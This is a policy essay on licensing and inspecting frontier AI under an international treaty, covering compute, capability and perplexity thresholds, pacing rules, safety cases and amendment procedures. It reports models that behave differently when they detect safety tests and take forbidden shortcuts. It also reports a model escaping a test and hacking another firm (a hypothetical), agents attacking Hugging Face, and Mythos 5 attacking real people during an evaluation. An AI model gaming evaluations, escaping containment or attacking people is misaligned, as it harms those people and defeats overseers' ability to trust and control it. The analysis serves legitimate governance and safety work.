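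The largest training runs need enormous sites. Belfield estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A site that size would be hard to hide from satellites. AI inspectors would also have far fewer sites to visit than the IAEA, which worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. According to estimates that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent. Inspectors could therefore do most of their work with the consent of only two governments, but neither has ever had to accept full nuclear safeguards on its own territory. Belfield concedes that his argument would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers learned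 to spread a training run over many smaller sites.

Inspectors could detect some hidden training runs by measuring compute. Take a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed. It does about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days and about twelve times as much in a year. An inspector who could account for 95 percent of the year's compute would notice a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because it would take up about 8 percent of the total. But the inspector could not tell from a FLOP count whether the chips had trained a weather model or one that can break into computers, whereas a laboratory can tell from a speck of uranium whether it is close to weapons grade.

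No one knows what amount of compute would mark a threshold of danger for AI, as 8 kg does for plutonium. The nuclear figures also began as a committee's provisional estimates, as defenders of the analogy can fairly point out, but the committee could work from the known physics of a chain reaction.

The claim that civilian uses can be separated from military ones fits AI worst. Fuel for most power reactors contains about 4 percent uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it much further. But an AI model that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in anyone else's. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid such training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

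Defenders can reply that nuclear technology never divided cleanly into peaceful and military uses either. A centrifuge plant built for reactor fuel can also produce material for bombs, so the IAEA monitors the plant. Chemistry is even closer to AI, because ordinary chemical factories can make ingredients for weapons. Wasil notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to a member state at 12 hours' notice. These are good arguments for monitoring data centres, but they do not help much once a model has left one. A safety licence like the NRC's avoids part of the problem, because the regulator does not have to separate peaceful uses from military ones to decide whether Alder can run its model without an accident.

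Copying has no nuclear parallel. A good enough count will show that a thief has taken 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, but no count would show that a spy had copied Alder's weights, because Alder would still have them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a company could probably keep out criminal hacking groups. Some developers publish their weights, so people can copy them without stealing them. Gomes notes that the Hugging Face platform hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people could run compressed versions of such models on ordinary computers.

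Gomes would therefore move the checks into the hardware, using chips that can prove what they have been running, and create an international body similar to the IAEA. He accepts that older chips without these features would be a problem for years.

AI inspectors would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors in reaction time. A data centre takes years to build and a frontier training run takes months, so inspectors on site would have a long warning before a model was finished. Once training ended, they would have less time to react than nuclear inspectors do, because Alder could start using its model the same day, while a state that has diverted plutonium must still build the bomb.

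Wasil stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone and must leave punishment to the Security Council and the IAEA's own members. Wasil still thinks inspection is worthwhile, because governments can use findings from a body they trust.

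## What a licence would permit and where the threshold lies

A reactor licence covers one machine at one site, but a regulator could require an AI developer to hold a licence at any of several stages: renting or building data centres, training a model, using it internally, or selling public access to it. The drafters also need to set a threshold below which no licence is required, or every university laboratory would have to apply.

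### One model and five possible licences

Suppose Alder books 100,000 chips in a data centre in January and trains its new model from February to April. In May its engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments, some of them for the next model. In June, copies of the model escape from a security test and break into another firm's computers. Alder fixes the fault and puts the model on sale in September. In November a spy copies the weights.

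A licence for the developer would have let Norland's regulator examine Alder's security, staff and record before any of this began. That might well have prevented the theft, and perhaps the escape. But the regulator would have known nothing about this particular model, which could be dangerous even if the company that trained it was careful.

If the licence covered the data centre, the operator would have to check who was renting its chips and for what. This is the best way to find a company that never applied for a licence. It helps much less once a model's weights have been copied outside the data centre.

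If each training run required a licence, the regulator could refuse a model before it existed, so that model could not escape or be stolen. But the regulator would have to decide before anyone knew what the model would be able to do. Developers also keep changing a model after the main training run, so the version they sell may differ considerably from the one in the application.

A licence for internal use would require Alder to test the model in May, before its engineers relied on it. Unlike a licence for public release, it would cover the June escape and the work on the next model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to assess how companies train their models as well as the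 finished products. Internal use is hard to police, though, because only the company's own staff see it.

Release is the easiest stage to police, since a regulator can buy access like any other customer. Rules on release protect the public from customers who want help building a weapon or committing fraud. But by the time Alder releases its model in September, the model has already been in use for four months.

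The most practical arrangement is probably to give the developer a standing licence and require separate approvals before a large training run and before the first internal use of the resulting model. Releasing the model would then need only a short further check, unless Alder planned to publish the weights, which it could not take back. Data centre operators would have the simpler duty of reporting who their customers are.

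### Training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a run by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and the days they ran.

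That run is just under the common threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Alder might have chosen its size for that reason. Alder could also leave out of its total the compute used for reinforcement learning after the main run, in which developers reward the model for good answers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prevents this omission by counting the original run together with later reinforcement learning and other substantial changes.

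The bigger weakness is that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A licence requirement at 10²⁶ FLOP would already have missed some frontier models it was meant to cover. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, but that the strongest may have used more.

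backslashN's worry was that small, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. The arithmetic supports it. At the chip speeds in the earlier example, 10,000 chips need 300 days to do 10²⁶ FLOP but only 90 days to do 3 × 10²⁵.

Drafters can address this by setting a much lower threshold. MIRI's 2025 draft international agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. On Belfield's estimate, GPT-4 used twenty times the 10²⁴ limit, and Alder's 100,000 chips would reach that limit in about seven hours. The draft also requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 was the standard AI chip of 2023, and sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

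MIRI can set the threshold so low because it wants a halt. A licensing authority could require developers to apply for a licence at the same figures, but it would then have to process applications for a great many training runs far below the frontier.

### Tested capability

In 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted strict rules only for systems more powerful than any technology yet created. They warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. A capability threshold follows that idea by requiring a licence only if testers find that a model can, for example, break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through making a pathogen.

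A capability threshold is much closer than a FLOP count to what governments care about. But before a training run, testers can only extrapolate from smaller models, so the threshold suits internal use and release better than training.

Developers can game the tests by making little effort to draw out a model's abilities or by training it to do badly on the tested tasks. A model may also underperform when it detects a test, even if nobody intended that. The regulator's best protection is to run the tests itself, with full access to the model and with questions the developer has never seen.

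Tests go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, tracks the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. It is now up to 27 hours for public models, and METR reports that their abilities are getting harder to measure. A test hard enough for today's best model may be useless for ranking next year's. The threshold can last longer than the test, since a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous after a stronger one appears.

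Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many such tests into one scale, so that researchers can compare models over time. A treaty could set its threshold at a score on a scale like this and add new tests as old ones became too easy. But a model with a middling average score may be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at everything else, so the treaty would still need separate limits for the most dangerous skills.

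### Spending and revenue

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Revenue is easy to audit, and the test spares small companies the cost of compliance.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with rich investors can train a frontier model before it earns anything, and a state project such as Cedar may never have revenue. A law could count the cost of the training run instead, but Sorland could sell Cedar chips and electricity at a tenth of the market price. The regulator would then have to value the compute at market prices, which amounts to counting the compute. As costs fall, a fixed spending threshold would also exempt larger training runs. Spending and revenue are therefore more useful for judging what fees and paperwork a licence holder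 can bear than for deciding who needs a licence.

### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that involves neither chips nor exam questions, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). A lower score means better prediction.

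At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

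OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is a drop in perplexity only from 2.7 to 2.1.

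Eight days later, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded the yardstick into a proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule, all of which a licensing authority would have to settle.

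Perplexity has advantages as a licensing threshold. The developer can measure it during training, so a regulator could halt a run that was going further than planned. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a FLOP count does not. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits, in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

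Comparing companies is harder. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a page equally well, with the logarithms adding up to 800, but one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their scores are 0.8 and 1.0. A regulator could fix the token problem by dividing by the number of characters instead. It would also need a secret text that no developer in either state had trained on, and Sorland would be unlikely to accept OpenAI's private code for this purpose.

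Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three faults with it as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), compares OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

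Kaplan also argued that developers could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. He argued that a cap on pretraining alone would also push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

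A perplexity limit might go out of date quickly. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among openly published reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so neatly, particularly because a cap would push companies to work harder on everything it did not cover. OpenAI's models also improved greatly through later training, while their perplexity scores, Mowshowitz notes, barely moved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

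It is also unclear where to set a perplexity limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Negotiators who set a treaty's limit at 0.70 would be guessing which abilities models past that limit would have. Perplexity would be useful as an early warning that triggers fuller tests, but a regulator that relied on it alone would have let o3 through.

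Besides loss, Kaplan suggested tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is the most relevant to a limit on pace.

### Limits on pace as a licence condition

Most licences limit what the holder may do, but a licence could also limit how soon the holder may take the next step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also slow the advance of the frontier as a whole and set speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before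 using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The wait matters most if progress speeds up sharply. If Alder took 180 days to build a much stronger model and each new model halved the time needed for the next, the following models would take 90 days, 45 days, 22 days and so on, and all of them, however many there were, would arrive within 360 days of the start. If Alder instead had to wait 75 days before using each model to work on its successor, and the successor depended on that work, it could build fewer than five models a year. Evaluators would have at least 75 days to study each one. At the slower pace of earlier years, the same rule would have slowed development very little.

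Whether Alder has to wait then depends on how the law defines "much stronger". If the law defined it as a jump of ten points on some capability scale, Alder could build a series of models, each nine points better than the last, and never wait. The drafters could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that had gone through a full wait. They would still need a scale that both states accepted.

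Alder could also relabel its work, saying that the new model was only for improving a product or testing safety when the results would go straight into the next model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same problem in deciding which uses of compute a pacing rule should restrict. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up AI. They would still exempt narrowly defined safety work, so that companies could use their remaining compute to make models safer. An embedded evaluator with access to Alder's internal records could judge most of these cases, which would be nearly impossible from outside.

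If only Norland imposed the wait, three rounds of 75 days would take more than seven months, about as long as the American lead over China that Finke reported. An international licence could impose the same wait on Alder and Cedar. In his September essay, Amodei asked the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

### Three hard cases

Elm, a small unlicensed company, distils Alder's model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. Generating 300 billion tokens with Alder's 500-billion-parameter model therefore takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training Elm's 20-billion-parameter model on them takes another 3.6 × 10²². The total is about a three-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP. At $10 per million tokens, the answers cost Elm $3 million.

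Elm's model would probably be weaker than Alder's, but it might still be dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss it, though MIRI's range for approval would cover it. A perplexity threshold would also miss it if Elm started from an older published model and did the copying in the second stage of training, because perplexity describes only the first stage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered distilled models if the compute cost more than $5 million, but Elm's would cost less. A capability test would work if the regulator could call in models of any size. Alder's licence could also require it to watch for customers who buy answers in bulk.

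In another case, Alder changes nothing in the model but uses more computing on each question. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or a thousand copies can work on one problem for a week. Training compute and perplexity stay the same; overfeed.news reports that OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Testers will see the gain in capability only if they use as much computing as a determined user would. Alder's licence should therefore state the most computing per task that the regulator used in testing the model, and require new approval to exceed it, much as a reactor licence sets operating limits. Data centre operators could help enforce this, because running a thousand copies for a week takes a lot of chips.

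The last case is a training run divided among four data centres, each doing 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but each operator sees a run well below the threshold. The rule has to count all the compute used to train a model, wherever it is done and whichever company pays, including the compute used for any partly trained model the developer buys. Operators would report large customers to a shared register so that a regulator could add up the parts. The register would have to be international because the sites could be in several countries. If Cedar used two data centres in Sorland and two in a country outside the treaty, inspectors would find only the two runs in Sorland, each of legal size, and would have to infer the rest from how good the finished model was.

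## Setting and revising common safety standards among rivals

Once a regulator has decided that Alder needs a licence, it must decide what Alder has to do to get one. A safety standard can specify the method a developer must use or the result it must reach, or it can require the developer to argue convincingly that its system is safe enough. Norland and Sorland would have to agree on the standard, and agree on a revision each time changes in the technology made it outdated.

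### Three ways to write the same rule

In the hypothetical case, copies of Alder's model escaped from a security test in June. A rule against such escapes could take any of these forms.

- Prescribed method: developers shall test a model's hacking ability only on computers with no connection to the internet, and two employees shall check the isolation before each test.
- Required result: in 30,000 attempts under test conditions, the model shall never reach a computer outside the test environment.
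- Safety case: before testing starts, the developer shall submit a reasoned argument, with evidence, that an escape is unlikely enough, and shall wait until the regulator accepts it.

An inspector can check the first rule in an afternoon, which matters when the inspector comes from a rival state. But the rule goes out of date once models can escape without a cable, such as through a malicious file that an engineer carries to another machine. It also stops Alder from using a better method.

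The second rule lets Alder choose the method, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a model makes n independent attempts without escaping, we can be 95 percent confident that its true escape rate is below about 3/n. For 30,000 attempts, that limit is about 1 in 10,000. If Alder then ran the model on a million tasks, it could still escape nearly 100 times.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Alder's safety case might claim that its model cannot escape, that monitoring would stop it in time if it did, and that it has shown no tendency to try. The regulator would look for the weakest of those claims. Safety cases suit a technology that changes quickly, because Alder has to write a new argument for each new model. They also depend heavily on how critically the regulator reads them. In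 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in the air, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

A sensible common standard would probably prescribe methods for a few basics, such as isolation and the protection of weights, and use safety cases for the rest. Sorland's inspector can check that a computer has no network connection, but she would find it much harder to tell whether Norland's regulator had been too lenient in accepting a 200-page safety case.

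### Rules that could seed a common standard

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring safety cases. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is one of these. A company that signs the code must write a safety framework and assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, and usually has to let independent evaluators test the model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the Act binds everyone who sells such models in the EU, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover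 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. So far, the law relies more on trust than on verification. It does not require an outside audit, and the state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties.

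New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

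President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under its four layers of control, developers should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other".

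In December the companies each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Each company will write its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

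These texts differ more than they seem to, both in their deadlines and in what they count as an incident. After its model's escape in June, Alder would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California, while the EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. An escape that hurt nobody might therefore never be reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A common deadline would be of little use until negotiators agreed on the common definition of an incident that Bengio asked for.

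None of the five sets a minimum safety level for all models or makes developers wait for approval. They also don't apply to a company like Cedar unless it sells abroad. The EU's list of risks, New York's deadline and Illinois's audits would still make a reasonable first draft of common standards, since several leading companies will soon have to comply with all three.

### Why rivals bargain over safety rules

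Suppose Alder already tests its models on isolated computers, Cedar relies on constant monitoring, and the two methods would prevent escapes equally well. A rule requiring isolation would delay Cedar by four months and Alder not at all, while a rule requiring monitoring would do the reverse. Either rule would delay Birch by one month. All three companies would prefer either rule to none, but Alder and Cedar each have a reason to hold out for the rule that matches their own method, and no rule is in force while they argue.

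The negotiators could adopt both rules, which would delay Alder and Cedar by four months each, so neither would gain on the other. Birch would be delayed by only two months and would gain two months on each of them. The negotiators could instead accept either method if the developer made a good case for it, but they would then argue over what counts as a good case. The bargaining gets even harder when a strict rule would also keep out newcomers.

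Recent American proposals fit this pattern. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices. Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security + Technology explains that in June, OpenAI proposed that the federal government write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. OpenAI already had to comply with California's. A rule that companies already meet stops them from dropping the practice when competition gets tougher, but it will rarely make them safer than they were.

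Companies also know things about their own models that would change the negotiation. Alder may have found that its latest model can defeat the usual monitoring. If Alder tells the other parties, they may write a stricter rule and also learn how capable the model is. Alder can also exaggerate the cost of a rule it dislikes, and Sorland's diplomats can play down Cedar's abilities to keep a threshold above them.

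In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone negotiating a containment standard that spring would have needed to know about those concerns. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed embarrassing test incidents, and companies might share more if they could report failures in confidence to the body that drafts the standards, as American reactor operators do through INPO.

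### Who decides when states disagree

A treaty that requires every state to agree to changes is easier to join, because no state has to fear that the others will rewrite the rules against it. It is also very hard to update, because a single government that benefits from delay can block any change. Switzerland's post-Fukushima proposal on older reactors failed because it needed consensus.

Under a weighted majority, larger players get more votes. If votes followed estimated shares of AI supercomputing power, the United States would have about 75 percent, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. With a threshold of 75 percent or less, the United States could pass any rule alone, and China would be unlikely to join on those terms. China could block a rule only if the threshold were above 85 percent, in which case passing a rule would still require the consent of both rivals.

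The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a better rule. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision takes effect six months after formal notice and binds even those who voted against it. An AI treaty could require separate majorities among the states with frontier developers and among the rest. With only two frontier states, though, both would have to agree.

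An expert board would be faster and would understand the subject better. It could reasonably update test questions, sample sizes and security measures without asking governments each time. But how much risk of catastrophe to accept is a political question, and governments would want to decide it themselves. The board's members would also have to come from a small pool of people who often move between research, government and the companies. *Trust but Verify*, for instance, credits a writer who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI.

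OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body, which they want to model on the American financial industry's self-regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That self-regulator oversees brokers, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most changes to its rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies plan to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. Such a body could write technical standards quickly, and a treaty could adopt the good ones, but the body would be a poor judge of how much delay its own members should accept.

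Treaty amendments usually need states' express acceptance, but under tacit acceptance an amendment binds states unless enough of them object. Shipping adopted this rule because express acceptance had proved too slow. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, two-thirds of members had to accept each amendment expressly, and governments were so slow that none of the amendments they agreed in the following years ever took effect. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment counts as accepted after a set period of at least a year, unless objections come from more than a third of members or from members whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. It takes effect six months later, so the whole process takes at least 18 months.

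Tacit acceptance works far better against governments' inattention than against their opposition. SOLAS does not bind a government that has objected to an amendment. If an AI treaty copied that exception, Norland could object to an inconvenient rule and exempt Alder from it. To prevent this, negotiators would have to remove the exception or let the other states stop recognising the objector's licences. If the treaty weighted objections by computing power, as SOLAS does by tonnage, the United States could block any amendment alone, but China could not.

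### How fast standards would have to change

The 18 months begin only after governments have agreed on the text. If METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months while a new rule waited to take effect:

18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32

The task length would grow 32-fold, from METR's current 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work by a skilled person. A rule might require a person to review an AI agent's work at the end of each task. The agent could do three or four days' worth of work between reviews when governments agreed on the rule, but five months' worth by the time it became binding.

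Nobody knows whether the trend will last, and danger doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. But the problem would remain even if the doubling time were twice as long, because task length would still grow more than fivefold in 18 months.

In exceptional cases, SOLAS lets a conference of governments shorten the objection period from a year to six months. A rule would then take effect in 12 months, during which METR's measure would grow about tenfold at the current pace. Aviation regulators can move much faster. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the American regulator grounded 171 aircraft of that type.

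An AI treaty could similarly let the licensing authority impose an emergency rule immediately, which would lapse after 90 days unless the member states confirmed it. Alder would worry that Sorland might claim an emergency the week before Alder's launch to delay it. The treaty could require a documented incident first and apply the emergency rule to every licence holder, so that Sorland could not delay Alder without also delaying Cedar. Even then, a rule that bans one risky practice is much easier to write quickly than a new safety test.

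Some rules could tighten automatically. The treaty might require 500 hours of outside testing for a model that can do 27-hour tasks, and double the requirement whenever the task length doubled. After 18 months, each new model would need 16,000 hours of testing, or a year's work for eight people. After three years, it would need 512,000 hours, or a year's work for 256 people. No regulator could hire that many qualified evaluators for every model, so it would have to let AI do much of the testing or stop issuing licences.

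A simpler option would be to give the tests an expiry date. If the treaty's members did not renew them within six months, no developer could train a larger model until the members did so. Slow negotiations would then delay developers instead of leaving them with outdated rules. But a state whose developer had fallen behind might refuse to renew the tests, since a freeze would hurt the leading developer more.

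### Models that recognise a safety test

Even a standard that kept up with the technology would need tests that measured how a model behaves in real use, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

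A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, so the 96 percent figure does not show how often suspicion affected behavior. Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring this. Investigators examined the model's internal workings and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimated whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

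*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, was given a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, but if a standard allowed shortcuts in at most 10 percent of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on whether the prompt included that line.

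Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found an error in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the right purpose and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured. A regulator could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because it would not know in advance whether a given score was too high or too low.

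Neither state could avoid the problem by relying on its own developers. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Norland and Sorland therefore share an interest in better tests, although a state that found one might be tempted to keep it for its own companies.

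Standards that require a particular test result are weakened most when a model can detect testing, because they depend on the score. A prescribed method, such as using an isolated computer, works whether or not the model detects a test. A safety case can still use test results, but the developer would have to explain why they should hold in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes evidence that could support this explanation: monitoring during training and everyday use, and audits in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

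Bad test results deserve more weight than good ones. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a UK AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. A licensing authority could therefore refuse approval after a bad result and allow only limited internal use, under close monitoring, after a good one. The developer could then ask for wider permission once several weeks of records from real work agreed with the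 test results.

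## What inspectors would need to see

Suppose Norland and Sorland have agreed on a safety standard. To check whether Cedar follows it, Norland has to answer three questions. Has Sorland declared every large computing site? Is each declared site being used for the work its owner reports? Does Cedar test, secure and monitor its models as the standard requires? Inspectors can answer much of the first question without entering the sites, but they need access to machines for the second, and to people and internal documents for the third.

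Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and point out that a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect misuse of a declared site nine times in ten but a secret site only three times in ten, the regime's chance of catching a careful cheat is about three in ten, and better checks at the declared sites would hardly change that.

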